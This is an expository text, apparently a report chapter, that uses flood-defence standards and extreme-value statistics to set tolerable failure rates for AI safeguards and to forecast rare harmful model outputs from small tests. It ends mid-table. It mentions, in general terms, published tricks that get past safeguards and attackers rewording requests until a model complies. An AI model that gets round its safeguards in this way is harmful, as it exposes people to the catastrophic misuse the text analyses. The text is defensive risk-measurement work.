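A power-law tail would be much worse than an exponential one. If its exponent is 2, dividing the chance of exceedance by four means doubling the height of the wall, however high it already is, whereas with an exponential tail it takes a fixed step of about 55 centimetres in the example. If the yearly chance of water above *h* metres is c/h², where *c* is a constant, the total to minimise becomes k·h + V·c/(d·h²), and the best height is the cube root of 2·c·V/(d·k). Multiplying the stakes by ten therefore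 multiplies the best height by the cube root of 10, about 2.15, instead of adding a fixed amount.

Suppose two coasts have the same 1 in 100 chance each year of water above 1 metre. The other numbers are as before, except that builders start from zero height.

| Damage from a flood | Exponential tail: best height and yearly chance of failure | Power law of exponent 2: best height and yearly chance of failure |
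|---|---|---|
| 50 billion euros | 3.4 metres, 1 in 42,000 | 6.9 metres, 1 in 4,800 |
| 500 billion euros | 4.3 metres, 1 in 420,000 | 14.9 metres, 1 in 22,000 |

On the heavy-tailed coast, the planner should build twice as high as on the other coast and still accept almost nine times the risk, because each further reduction in risk costs more. If the stakes are ten times higher, the added cost is 800 million euros on the heavy-tailed coast and 92 million on the other. The two coasts looked identical at the 1-metre mark, so to tell them apart the planner has to fit a tail to whatever extreme data exist.

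Nobody knows which shape describes the load on an AI safeguard. One reason to suspect a heavy tail is that attackers' budgets vary by large factors. RAND's two highest levels of attack on model weights, for example, differ a hundredfold in cost. If capability grows in proportion to spending, a developer who wants to stop the next rarer kind of attacker has to multiply the safeguard's strength. But capability may grow much more slowly than spending, which would make the tail thinner.

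### Designing for a physical maximum

For dams whose failure would probably kill people, American engineers have long used the *probable maximum precipitation* instead of choosing a probability. This is the greatest depth of rain that meteorologists consider physically possible over a given area in a given time. To estimate it, meteorologists take the heaviest storms on record, scale up the moisture in each to the most that the air there could plausibly hold, and move the storms over the dam's catchment. Engineers then calculate the resulting flood and make the spillway large enough to pass it.

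A true maximum rainfall would settle how rare a storm to design for, but the estimate depends on which storms happened to occur near enough to count and on the judgement of the people who scale them up. *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024), a report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, recommended giving up the idea of an upper bound. It redefined the quantity as a depth of rain with an extremely low chance of being exceeded each year in a specified climate, and recommended moving towards estimating it from detailed computer simulations of the atmosphere. Under this definition, somebody must choose that chance, as the Dutch do.

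AI capability has no known maximum, not even a disputed one. No known law limits how well a computer program can plan an attack in the way that temperature limits how much water the air can hold. Physics does limit the speed and energy efficiency of computers, but those limits are so far beyond present machines that they are no more useful than van Dantzig's 40 metres. Human expert performance isn't a maximum either, since chess programs have overtaken the best players.

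Performance on an individual task has an upper limit. A model cannot succeed more than 100% of the time, and instructions for making a known poison cannot be better than complete and correct. A developer worried about such a task can skip the estimate, assume perfect help, and ask what would still stand in the attacker's way, such as the price of the ingredients or a supplier who checks customers. The method covers only tasks that somebody has thought of, so it gives no limit for a model that invents a new kind of attack.

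### When the average breaks down

Van Dantzig's formula always gives a finite answer because it caps the damage at *V*, the value of everything behind the dike. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman proved that without such a cap, the expected benefit of preventing a catastrophe can be infinite. He called this result the dismal theorem.

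Suppose that a disaster cuts consumption to a fraction exp(−y) of its present level, so that larger values of *y* are worse. Economists usually assume that an extra unit of consumption matters more to poorer people. On a standard formula its value rises as exp(η·y), where η measures how strongly people dislike risk. The average of this value over all possible disasters is finite if the probability of *y* falls off like a bell curve, which is faster than the value rises, but infinite if the probability follows a power law, which falls more slowly. Weitzman argued that the power law is hard to avoid, because anyone who estimates the spread of a bell curve from limited data has to allow for having underestimated it, and this makes extreme losses more probable. To get a finite answer he had to put a bound on the loss, and the answer then depended heavily on the bound.

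William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the formula places an unlimited value on keeping consumption above zero. A society that valued consumption this way would give up nearly all its income to remove an arbitrarily small chance of extinction, which no society does. Nordhaus also pointed out that people can react. In his own model of the climate and the economy, catastrophe required several unfavourable assumptions at once and a failure to change policy. This is less reassuring for AI, where a harmful capability may arrive with a single release and leave months rather than decades to respond.

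The mathematician and former trader Nassim Taleb argues that averages are the wrong tool whenever ruin is possible, because nobody can recover from ruin. He and four co-authors made this case in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). An activity with a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin each year will almost certainly end in ruin if it continues long enough, however large the gains along the way. Only where the harm could spread without limit, they would therefore forbid such activities unless somebody shows that they are safe. They considered nuclear accidents local enough for ordinary risk management, but not genetically modified crops, a classification that many biologists reject.

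The argument is strongest for a risk that never goes away. By contrast, a chance of ruin that starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves every year adds up to less than 1 in 5,000 over all time. AI is more like the shrinking risk if safeguards improve faster than the load grows, and people who disagree about whether that will happen will also disagree about how far to apply Taleb's rule.

Critics of all such reasoning object that it lets tiny probabilities of vast harm justify anything. Someone who counts 10^30 possible future lives can claim that a one in 10^20 chance of losing them is an expected loss of ten billion lives. They could claim such a chance for almost any new product, and for almost any ban, since the banned product might have prevented the disaster. Nobody has evidence precise enough to estimate a probability that small, so the result is a guess multiplied by 10^30.

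A common remedy is to ignore risks below some cut-off, but whether a risk falls below it depends on how the planner divides risks up. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing somebody through a technical failure. An owner might reasonably accept that risk. If the manufacturer sells 1,000 cars, it can expect one death in a hundred years, and if it sells 10 million, it can expect 100 deaths every year. An AI company could likewise be right that the risk from each query is negligible even if the risk from all its queries together is not, so any cut-off has to apply to the total.

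Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who once oversaw regulation in the White House, takes a middle position. *Maximin* (2020) examines the rule of choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. Sunstein calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, because people who always guard against the worst would give up enormous benefits. He makes exceptions where the worst outcome is so bad that an ordinary cost-benefit test would justify removing it, and where the tail is fat or nobody can assign probabilities. Even then, he hesitates if removing the danger would be very expensive or would forfeit a chance of extraordinary gain.

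By this test, a filter that blocks help with pandemic viruses and costs a company 1% of its revenue is an easy case. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability that a chatbot will help someone start a pandemic, the worst outcome is millions of deaths, and the filter is cheap. Banning all AI models that know biology is a hard case, since it would also stop them from helping develop vaccines.

### Which damage calls for extreme design

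Specifying the kind of damage resolves much of this dispute. Planning for the average loss works when losses are small, independent and easy to repair. A shop whose chatbot wrongly grants a 20-euro refund in one of every thousand chats loses about 20,000 euros over a million chats. The shop can sensibly compare that loss with the price of a better chatbot, and building a safeguard against the worst possible refund would be a waste.

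Irreversible damage changes the calculation, because later gains can't make up for it. Van Dantzig saw this limit to his own method. He doubted that a country faces enough comparable disasters for an average to guide it. He also drew the loss from a flood as a curve that jumps upwards at an unknown point, where too few resources remain to reclaim the land, and levels off further along, where the nation can no longer exist.

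Correlation matters even when each loss is modest. Suppose a thousand companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing a million euros to hackers. If the losses are independent, the total is usually close to 10 million euros a year. If the companies all rely on the same AI filter and the hackers get in through a flaw in it, they all lose money in the same year. The average is still 10 million a year, but it comes from a billion-euro loss about once a century and no losses in the other years. The companies could insure each other only if their losses were independent.

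Designing for extreme events also makes more sense when damage has a threshold, as with a dike, because a slightly weaker safeguard may give almost no protection. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) explored this with a toy model in which a system stays harmless until a fluctuating quantity, such as its computing resources or the intensity of attacks on it, passes a critical value. The system then jumps to a very different state, and the loss jumps too. If the loss keeps growing steeply beyond that point and the quantity can become very large, losses follow a power law. Perrier assumed the threshold instead of finding one in a real AI system, so this is only a possible way for a heavy tail to arise.

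A single model can need both methods. Its developer can manage wrong refunds by the average but should manage help with biological weapons by the extreme, because an epidemic can grow from a single release of a pathogen and its deaths can't be undone.

### From a yearly target to a rate per query

Suppose a company handles a billion queries a day, or 365 billion a year, and wants at most a 1% chance each year of even one output of some catastrophic kind. If each query independently has the same probability *q* of producing such an output, the chance of a year without one is (1 − q) raised to the power of 365 billion. Setting this to 99% gives *q* of about 3 in 10^14, or one query in 36 trillion. To be 95% sure by testing alone that the rate is this low, a tester would need to run about 110 trillion queries without a failure, or about 300 years of the company's traffic.

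Most bad outputs lead to no harm, because most people who get one have no wish to hurt anybody, and those who do still need skills, materials and luck. If one bad output in a thousand reaches somebody with harmful intentions, one such person in a hundred can act on it, and one attempt in ten succeeds, then one bad output in a million leads to harm. The company can then keep the yearly chance of harm at 1% while allowing about 3 bad outputs per 100 million queries, or about 27 a day, which it could plausibly measure.

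The weakest assumption in this argument concerns who gets the bad outputs. Ordinary users rarely ask how to make nerve gas, but people who want to make it will reword the request until something works. If half of all bad outputs went to people with harmful intentions, one in 2,000 would lead to harm, and the company could allow only about 20 bad outputs a year. The other assumptions also become less reliable as models improve, because a more capable model supplies some of the skill that attackers used to lack. The allowance of 27 a day therefore applies only to the model for which the company calculated it.

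Safeguard failures are also correlated across queries. Suppose that in one year out of a hundred, somebody publishes a trick that gets past the safeguards, and users obtain a million bad outputs before the developer reacts. The chance of a bad year is 1%, as intended, but the average rate of bad outputs is a million times the limit of 3 in 10^14. A developer who watches only the average rate would see almost no bad outputs for decades and then a million in one year. For such failures, it is better to limit both the yearly chance that somebody finds a trick and how long the trick keeps working.

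### What AI companies and laws have set so far

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) explain in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* why companies mostly chose thresholds of capability instead of risk. Risk estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and tend to give a very wide range instead of a clear threshold, so companies use capability as an imperfect substitute. The NRC also used a substitute when it set a limit for core damage, but it derived that limit from a stated risk to people, which the AI companies don't have.

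*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published frameworks of 12 companies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. None of the 12 stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI and xAI defined severe harm but didn't give the probability at which they would hold a model back. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, and xAI set its threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

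For comparison, the Expertise Network for Flood Protection estimates that once the dikes meet the new standards, the chance of a flood killing 10,000 people or more will be about 1 in 100,000 a year. Adding "at most 1 in 100,000 a year" to OpenAI's definition would turn it into a target of the same form, but OpenAI would have to defend the number.

Targets for the safeguards are almost as scarce. Stelling and colleagues looked for measurable ones, such as a 1% limit on the success rate of attempts to get past a model's refusals, and gave no company more than 10% of the available marks. The closest thing to a target is probably in xAI's framework of August 2025, which requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries in testing. xAI states no link between that test rate and the 100 deaths.

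California and the European Union let AI companies decide how rare a failure their safeguards should be built for. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk partly by size, as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It requires large developers to publish a framework and fines them up to $1 million for breaking it, but it sets no maximum probability for such an incident. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to define their own criteria for acceptable risk and to include a safety margin.

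A company that states no acceptable failure rate still accepts one, because any filter it releases has some chance of failing. Stelling and colleagues argue that stating the rate would let outsiders judge it and notice if the company later weakened the standard. They found no company that described how it had set its acceptable level of risk, and almost none that had sought outside advice or input from the public. In the Netherlands, by contrast, the government proposed the flood standards, parliament enacted them, and officials must review them every twelve years.

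## Estimating an extreme from a short record

No tide gauge has run long enough to show how high the water comes once in 10,000 years, so Wemelsfelder extended a straight line beyond his data. *Extreme-value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and tails, explains when such a line is justified and what to use when it isn't. Under fairly general conditions the far tail can take only a few shapes, but a short record often isn't enough to tell which one applies. Before disasters in Venezuela in 1999 and Germany in 2021, standard estimates gave little cause for concern.

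### The largest value in each block

Someone with 50 years of daily rainfall records can treat each year as a block and take its wettest day. Statisticians call these 50 values *block maxima*. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett showed in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko proved more rigorously in 1943, that as the blocks get longer, the rescaled maxima can settle into only three families of distribution. This theorem is the counterpart for maxima of the central limit theorem, which says that averages tend towards a bell curve for almost any distribution of the individual observations.

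One formula, the generalised extreme-value distribution, covers all three families. The chance that a block's maximum stays below *x* is

exp(−[1 + ξ·(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

Here μ sets the location and σ the spread. The *tail index* ξ (the Greek letter xi) sets how slowly the tail thins out:

- If ξ is negative, the tail has an upper limit that no observation can pass. This is the Weibull family.
- If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, like Wemelsfelder's straight line, and the formula becomes exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/σ)). This is the Gumbel family.
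- If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with exponent 1/ξ. This is the Fréchet family, and the heavy-tailed coast of the earlier example, with its exponent of 2, has a ξ of 0.5.

There are so few families because the largest value in a century is also the largest of ten decade maxima. If the distribution of decade maxima has already settled, the distribution of century maxima must have the same shape, with only the location and spread changed, and no other families have this property. The property also allows extrapolation. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (Belzile and Davison, 2020) gives the rule that moving from one-year to 100-year maxima multiplies the spread by 100^ξ. If ξ is zero, the spread stays the same and the distribution moves up by 4.6σ. If ξ is 0.2, the spread grows 2.5 times, and if ξ is −0.2, it shrinks to 0.4 times its original size.

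The theorem assumes that the observations are independent, or only weakly dependent, and come from the same distribution. It also assumes that the distribution of the rescaled maxima settles to a limit as the blocks get longer, which never happens for counts that follow a Poisson distribution. Finally, it applies to infinitely long blocks, whereas a year has 365 days. Sisson, Pericchi and Coles (2005), in *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards in the Caribbean*, had only monthly figures for a lake in Nicaragua, so each of their maxima was the largest of 12 numbers. They found that the formula fitted reasonably well but advised caution about its theoretical basis.

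### Every value above a threshold

Block maxima waste data, because the second-wettest day of a wet year may beat the wettest day of a dry one. The alternative is to choose a high threshold *u* and keep every observation above it. Theorems by August Balkema and Laurens de Haan in 1974 and James Pickands in 1975 show that, as the threshold rises, the amounts by which observations pass it approach the *generalised Pareto distribution*. Under it, the chance that an observation above the threshold passes it by more than *y* is

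(1 + ξ·y/σ)^(−1/ξ)

with exp(−y/σ) as the case for a ξ of zero. The tail index is the same one that governs the block maxima, although σ has a different value.

The theorem holds for the same distributions as the one on maxima, and it too describes a limit, here as the threshold becomes infinitely high. A threshold set too low includes ordinary values that carry little information about the tail, while one set too high leaves too few observations. For daily rainfall at Maiquetía, the airport on the Venezuelan coast near Caracas, Belzile and Davison chose a threshold of 27 millimetres. That left 142 exceedances from about 38 years, nearly four times the number of yearly maxima.

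To turn the fit into a yearly risk, an analyst also has to assume that exceedances arrive independently and at a constant rate. Rain often comes in spells, so analysts commonly treat wet days close together as a single storm and keep only the wettest day.

### What the tail index does to the estimate

Let *z* be the share of all observations that pass the threshold. The chance that any one observation passes a higher level *x* is then z·(1 + ξ·(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ). To find the level that one observation in *m* passes on average, set this chance equal to 1/m and solve for *x*:

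x = u + (σ/ξ)·((m·z)^ξ − 1)

When ξ is zero, the formula becomes x = u + σ·ln(m·z).

Suppose that a tester has 2,000 readings and that 100 of them, or 5%, pass a threshold of 10. The readings could be wave heights or scores for how harmful a chatbot's answers are, since the formula is the same for both. The scale σ is 2, and the tester wants the level that one reading in a million will pass. Then m·z is 50,000, and the three tail indices give these results:

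| Level passed on average by | ξ = −0.2 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of the 100 exceedances | 11.3 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| 10 of the 100 exceedances | 13.7 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| 1 of the 100 exceedances | 16.0 | 19.2 | 25.1 |
| 1 reading in a million | 18.9 | 31.6 | 87.1 |

In every column, half of the exceedances lie below about 11.4, so they hardly help in choosing between the columns. Only the few largest readings differ much, and chance affects those most. Yet the estimates for the one-in-a-million reading are about 19, 32 and 87.

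The standard error of the estimated tail index is about (1 + ξ)/√n, where *n* is the number of exceedances. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, uses this result to set minimum sample sizes. With 100 exceedances and a ξ near zero, the standard error is 0.1, so an estimate of zero has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.2, which covers all three columns. With 2,500 exceedances, which would take 50,000 readings, the interval for ξ narrows to between −0.04 and 0.04, and the interval for the level narrows to between 28 and 37.

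These ranges hold σ fixed at 2. In a real fit, errors in the estimates of σ and ξ tend to have opposite signs, which narrows the range for the level a little.

### Checking a fit

If the generalised Pareto distribution describes the tail above one threshold, it also describes the tail above every higher threshold, with the same ξ. An analyst can therefore test the model by fitting it at a series of thresholds and plotting the estimated ξ. If the estimate drifts as the threshold rises, the threshold is still too low or the model is wrong. The average amount by which observations exceed the threshold should also change linearly as the threshold rises.

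Goodness-of-fit checks compare the fitted curve with the exceedances, either by eye or with a formal test. When there are few exceedances, passing a check is weak evidence that the fitted tail is accurate. Zhou fitted tails to the scores given to language models' answers, with 100 exceedances per condition, and found that ξ differed by 0.28 between two conditions. Every fit passed a goodness-of-fit test, but the difference shrank to 0.009 with 15 times as many answers.

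A single number doesn't show all this, so the analyst should report an interval. The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, works badly here because the data rule out low values of an extreme much more firmly than high ones. Belzile and Davison recommend a *profile likelihood* interval. The analyst fixes the extreme at each of a range of values, fits the rest of the model to the data, and keeps the values that fit nearly as well as the best one. For the Venezuelan rain up to November 1999, they estimated the median of the largest daily total in 50 years, the level that the wettest day would pass in half of all such periods. The best estimate was 148 millimetres, and the interval ran from 109 to 247, which is 39 below the estimate and 99 above it. A refinement for small samples moved the interval to between 120 and 261.

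In Belzile and Davison's simulations with small samples of 20 to 50 exceedances, the usual fitting method also tended to put ξ too low. They warn that estimates far beyond the data therefore tend to underestimate the size of extreme events, which is the dangerous direction for sizing a safeguard.

### One number that includes the uncertainty

A builder has to choose one height for a wall, not a range from 19 to 87, and designing for the best estimate ignores the chance that the tail is heavier. *Bayesian prediction* accounts for this uncertainty in a single probability. The analyst starts with a range of plausible parameter values, gives more weight to those that explain the data well, and averages the chance of an exceedance over all of them.

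In the example, the best estimate for ξ was zero, which implied that one reading in a million would pass 31.6. Suppose that, given the data, ξ has a three-quarters chance of being zero, a one-eighth chance of being −0.2 and a one-eighth chance of being 0.2, which matches the standard error of 0.1. If ξ is −0.2, no reading can pass 20, so none passes 31.6. If ξ is 0.2, about 160 readings in a million pass 31.6. Weighted by these probabilities, the average is about 20 in a million, about twenty times the rate under the best estimate.

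The average rises because the two possible errors are unequal. The tester has overestimated the risk by one exceedance per million if the tail is lighter than the best estimate, but has underestimated it by about 159 per million if the tail is heavier. Uncertainty about the tail therefore raises the design level, even when the tail is as likely to be lighter as heavier.

### Venezuela, 1999

On 15 December 1999, after an unusually wet fortnight, 410 millimetres of rain fell at Maiquetía, almost three times the previous daily record. The day before had brought 120 millimetres, and the day after brought 290. Floods and landslides killed an estimated 30,000 people in the coastal state of Vargas.

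Earlier studies had used simple extreme-value methods and found nothing alarming. Coles and Pericchi (2003), in *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*, went back to the rainfall data from before the disaster and analysed them more carefully. Sisson and colleagues later set out what each choice had done to the estimated return period of a day with 410 millimetres:

| Analysis of the data from before the disaster | Estimated return period |
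|---|---|
| Yearly maxima, ξ fixed at zero, best fit | 17.6 million years |
| Yearly maxima, ξ fixed at zero, Bayesian prediction | 2.2 million years |
| Yearly maxima, ξ estimated, best fit | 4,280 years |
| Yearly maxima, ξ estimated, Bayesian prediction | 660 years |
| Daily rain above a threshold, Bayesian prediction | 260 years |
| The same, with separate tails for two seasons | 130 years |

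The largest change came from estimating ξ instead of fixing it at zero, which cut the return period about 4,000-fold. Hydrologists had long fixed it at zero, partly by tradition and partly because many familiar distributions lead to the Gumbel family, for which ξ is zero. For the Nicaraguan lake, fixing ξ at zero gave a return period of about 820,000 years for the water that Hurricane Mitch brought in 1998. Estimating ξ reduced that to about 900 years, and Bayesian prediction reduced it to about 300.

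An event with a return period of 130 years has about a one in three chance of occurring within 50 years. People who build towns below steep slopes plan for much smaller risks than that. *A fully probabilistic approach to extreme rainfall modeling* concludes more generally, in its 2003 reanalysis, that methods leaving out part of the uncertainty are bound to give over-optimistic forecasts.

A weakness of the reanalysis is that its designers knew what had happened. They chose to allow for two seasons, for example, which halved the return period. Sisson and colleagues tested this choice by treating the number of seasons as unknown. The data from before the disaster gave two seasons a probability of 87% and ruled out a single season, and the return period stayed at 130 years.

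Sisson and colleagues also acknowledge that caution can be expensive. For San Juan in Puerto Rico, the traditional method put the 100-year daily rainfall at 232 millimetres and the Bayesian method at 416. The Bayesian 1,000-year figure was 1,404 millimetres, and some hydrologists considered such amounts physically unrealistic. One remedy is to cut off the distribution at a physical maximum. Sisson and colleagues advise doing so only when that maximum is known, because a wrong limit would bring back the false confidence that the method is meant to remove.

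The choice of threshold mattered as much as the choice of ξ. Süveges and Davison (2010), in *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis*, fitted the December to April rain twice, leaving out December 1999. With a threshold exceeded on 3% of days, ξ was 0.27 and the return period of 410 millimetres was about 600 years. With a threshold exceeded on 1% of days, ξ was −0.03 and the return period was 30 million years. The standard error of ξ was 0.14 in both cases, and neither fit looked poor. According to the theorem, the approximation should be better at the higher threshold, but here that threshold gave the absurd return period of 30 million years.

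Süveges and Davison suggest that the record mixes several kinds of rain. A common kind with a light tail would account for most of the wettest 1% of days in most years, while a rare kind with a heavy tail would occasionally produce an enormous total. A follow-up study supports this. According to *Dragon-kings* (2012), it sorted the storms since 1961 into three types and placed the 1999 disaster among long rainy periods, a type with a heavy tail. Local convective storms had produced the other large totals.

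In the numerical example, suppose that 98 of every 100 exceedances come from an ordinary mechanism with a ξ of zero and the other two from a rare mechanism with a ξ of 0.5, both with a scale of 2. The rare mechanism then accounts for more than 95% of the readings above 31.6. A tester with 100 exceedances would have about two from the rare mechanism, and nothing would distinguish them from the rest. More data from the ordinary mechanism would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate.

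The daily series that analysts used began in 1961, so it left out earlier evidence of extreme rainfall. Belzile and Davison mention reports that 282 millimetres fell at Maiquetía over consecutive days in February 1951, and that a neighbouring station in the coastal mountains recorded 529.

### The Ahr, 2021

In July 2021 the Ahr, a small tributary of the Rhine in western Germany, flooded and killed 134 people. The flood destroyed the gauge at Altenahr before the water peaked. A first reconstruction from high-water marks estimated the peak flow there at 1,000 to 1,200 cubic metres per second.

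Before the July 2021 flood, the official 100-year flood at Altenahr was 241 cubic metres per second, according to the local yearbook article *Das Ahr Hochwasser im Juli 2021 die Wiederholung von 1804* (2023). The highest flow the gauge had measured was 236, in June 2016. The continuous record began only in 1946, so it left out floods of about 500 cubic metres per second in 1910 and about 1,090 in 1804. Historians of the river had estimated both from marks on old buildings and the shape of the valley.

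Vorogushyn, Apel and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of this omission in *Analyse der Hochwassergefährdung im Ahrtal unter Berücksichtigung historischer Hochwasser*. They fitted the generalised extreme-value distribution to the yearly maxima from 1946 to 2019, then fitted it again with five historical floods included. Nobody had measured the ordinary years before 1946, so they filled those gaps with values drawn at random from the modern record. They repeated this 10,000 times to capture the uncertainty.

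| | Gauge record only | With historical floods |
|---|---|---|
| Tail index ξ | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 100-year flood, cubic metres per second | 227 | 315 |
| 1,000-year flood, cubic metres per second | 322 | 609 |
| Return period of the 2021 flood | More than 100 million years | About 8,700 years |

The curve fitted to the gauge record matched the 74 measured years very well. No test on those years could have revealed the problem, which lay in the years before them. A 74-year record has a 48% chance of containing no flood of the size that comes once a century on average.

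The omission affected what residents could find out. Officials published a map of an "extreme" flood, which they defined as 1.26 times the 100-year flow. Based on the gauge record alone, a flood of that size should occur about once in 400 years, but three larger ones had occurred in 218 years. The map showed fairly little danger to built-up areas in Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, the town where about half of the valley's victims lived. Vorogushyn and colleagues simulated the 1804 flood with a computer model, and the simulated flood covered close to the same area as the 2021 flood.

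Leaving out old floods was normal practice. German rules did not require officials to include them, and estimating flows from flood marks on walls takes a lot of work. Rivers also change, so a flow from 1804 may not be comparable with flows in a channel that engineers have since straightened.

Even the longer record probably makes such floods look rarer than they are. The 90% interval for the return period of the 2021 flood runs from about 2,600 to 58,700 years. If the true figure were 8,700 years, the chance of two such floods within 218 years would be about 1 in 3,000. That figure is too low, because the period starts in one great flood year and ends in another. To reduce this bias, Vorogushyn and colleagues extended their artificial record to some years before 1804, but the fitted curve still ran well below the floods of 1804 and 1910.

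They suspect a mixture here too. Most yearly maxima on the Ahr come in winter, but the floods of 1804, 1888, 1910 and 2021 all came in summer. If rare summer storms produce the great floods, then the many winter floods in the record are little help in estimating how often great floods occur, and the real chance of a disaster could be much higher than the formula gives. Deposits on the valley floor also suggest a higher chance. *Fluvial deposits of the Ahr River reveal recurring high magnitude flood events*, a study of the last 1,500 years, found traces of the floods of 1804, 1910 and 2021 and of an unknown one from about the sixth century. It concludes that, over centuries, such floods are the rule on the Ahr.

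Vorogushyn and colleagues propose that flood maps show the largest reliably documented flood, or a realistic worst case, alongside the statistical estimate. Although the highest known water level was a weak rule for setting Dutch dike heights, it is a useful check on a formula. Any estimate that makes a documented event nearly impossible is probably wrong.

### Conditions for using the method

Both failures and the arithmetic of small samples lead to four conditions that anyone applying extreme-value statistics to rivers or AI systems should check.

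- *The process is stable.* The future has to follow the same distribution as the record. A changing climate breaks this condition slowly, and a new AI model can break it in a day. An analyst can look for trends in the record, but only knowledge of the process can show whether next year will resemble it. Old data help only if they meet the condition too.
- *The observations are independent.* Three wet days in one storm are closer to one observation than to three, and a thousand rewordings of one question to a chatbot may be closer to one question than to a thousand. *A case study of a "Dragon-King"* (2012) blames the failure in Venezuela partly on poor treatment of events that come in clusters. The analyst should group related observations and count the groups.
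- *One mechanism produces both the ordinary and the extreme events.* Warning signs are a ξ that jumps as the threshold rises, or record events that share a season, a cause or a type of user that the others lack. If there are several mechanisms, each needs its own fit, and a mechanism that has not yet acted during the record cannot get one.
- *There are enough exceedances for the distance of the extrapolation.* With 100 of them, the 95% interval for ξ is about 0.4 wide, and halving it takes four times as many. Zhou calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between two tails takes at least 1,570 exceedances from each, or about 31,400 observations if 5% pass the threshold. The analyst should put both ends of the interval for ξ into the return-level formula. If the two answers would lead to different safeguards, the record is too short to choose between them.

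## Forecasting rare model outputs from small tests

The extreme-value formulas need a record that contains some large values, and safety tests often produce none. If a chatbot refuses all of a thousand dangerous requests, the record is a thousand zeros. Developers still have to judge from such a test how the model will behave over billions of queries, but a test with no failures supports only a weak bound on the failure rate. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each query than whether the model refused.

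### What a clean test can show

If a model fails on each query independently with probability *p*, it gets through *n* queries without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate compatible with a test that found no failures, at 95% confidence. This rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. A thousand queries without a failure therefore put the failure rate below 0.3% at 95% confidence, which still allows up to 3,000 failures a day at a million queries a day. At 99% confidence the bound is 4.6/n, and a single failure in the test raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n.

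A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely supports no stronger claim. After *n* clean queries, the chance that the next *m* are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After a thousand clean queries, the next thousand have about a 50% chance of all being clean, and the next million have about a 0.1% chance. A tester with good reason to trust the model in advance can claim more, but the extra confidence comes from that reason rather than from the test.

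Software engineers faced this limit long before chatbots existed. Confirming a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the level aviation demands, would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one computer. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded that statistical methods cannot establish such reliability without an impractical amount of testing. Extrapolating from the decline in failures as programmers fix bugs did not solve the problem. Neither did running several separately written versions of a program, a design that relies on the versions failing independently.

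Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that critical software often has to meet requirements near or beyond the limit of what anyone can demonstrate. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood called the reliability levels that people can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

AI developers have less time to collect evidence than makers of aircraft software, which may fly unchanged for years. A new version of a chatbot is strictly a new system, so its clean record starts again from zero. The bound also holds only if the test queries resemble the ones users will send and whoever marks the answers notices every failure. Even if both conditions hold, no developer could run enough queries without a failure to confirm the earlier target of 3 in 10^14 per query.

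### A probability for every query

A model may refuse two requests in a test even though it would comply with one of them once in 50 tries and with the other once in ten billion. A tester who takes one answer to each cannot tell the two requests apart. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, therefore measure each request's elicitation probability and extrapolate from the highest probabilities.

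The tester can measure an elicitation probability by sampling many answers to the same query and counting the harmful ones, but this takes a lot of compute. A faster way is to choose one specific harmful sentence and calculate the chance that the model writes exactly that. This takes a single run, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment, and the chance of the sentence is the product of the probabilities of its fragments. The calculation misses every other wording of the same content.

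Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score is well below zero for a query that almost never works and well above zero for one that nearly always does. Because the score can be any number, any forecast of it converts back into a valid probability between 0 and 1.

They then assume that the scores have an exponential tail, which fixes the tail index at zero. If S(ψ) is the share of queries whose score exceeds ψ, this means that far enough up the tail

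log S(ψ) = a·ψ + b

where *a* is negative. It is Wemelsfelder's straight line with scores in place of water levels. Let Q(n) be the score that one query in *n* exceeds. S(Q(n)) is then 1/n, whose logarithm is −log n, so

−log n = a·Q(n) + b, and therefore Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues print the last formula with a minus sign in front of *b*, which does not follow from the step before it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give it with a plus sign in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*. The tester converts the forecast score back into a probability by calculating exp(−exp(−Q)).

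Suppose that the most dangerous query among 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.001, and the most dangerous among 1,000 has 0.01. The value of −log p has fallen from 6.91 to 4.61, or by a third. On a straight line it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase:

| Number of queries | −log p | Score | Elicitation probability of the top query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 (measured) |
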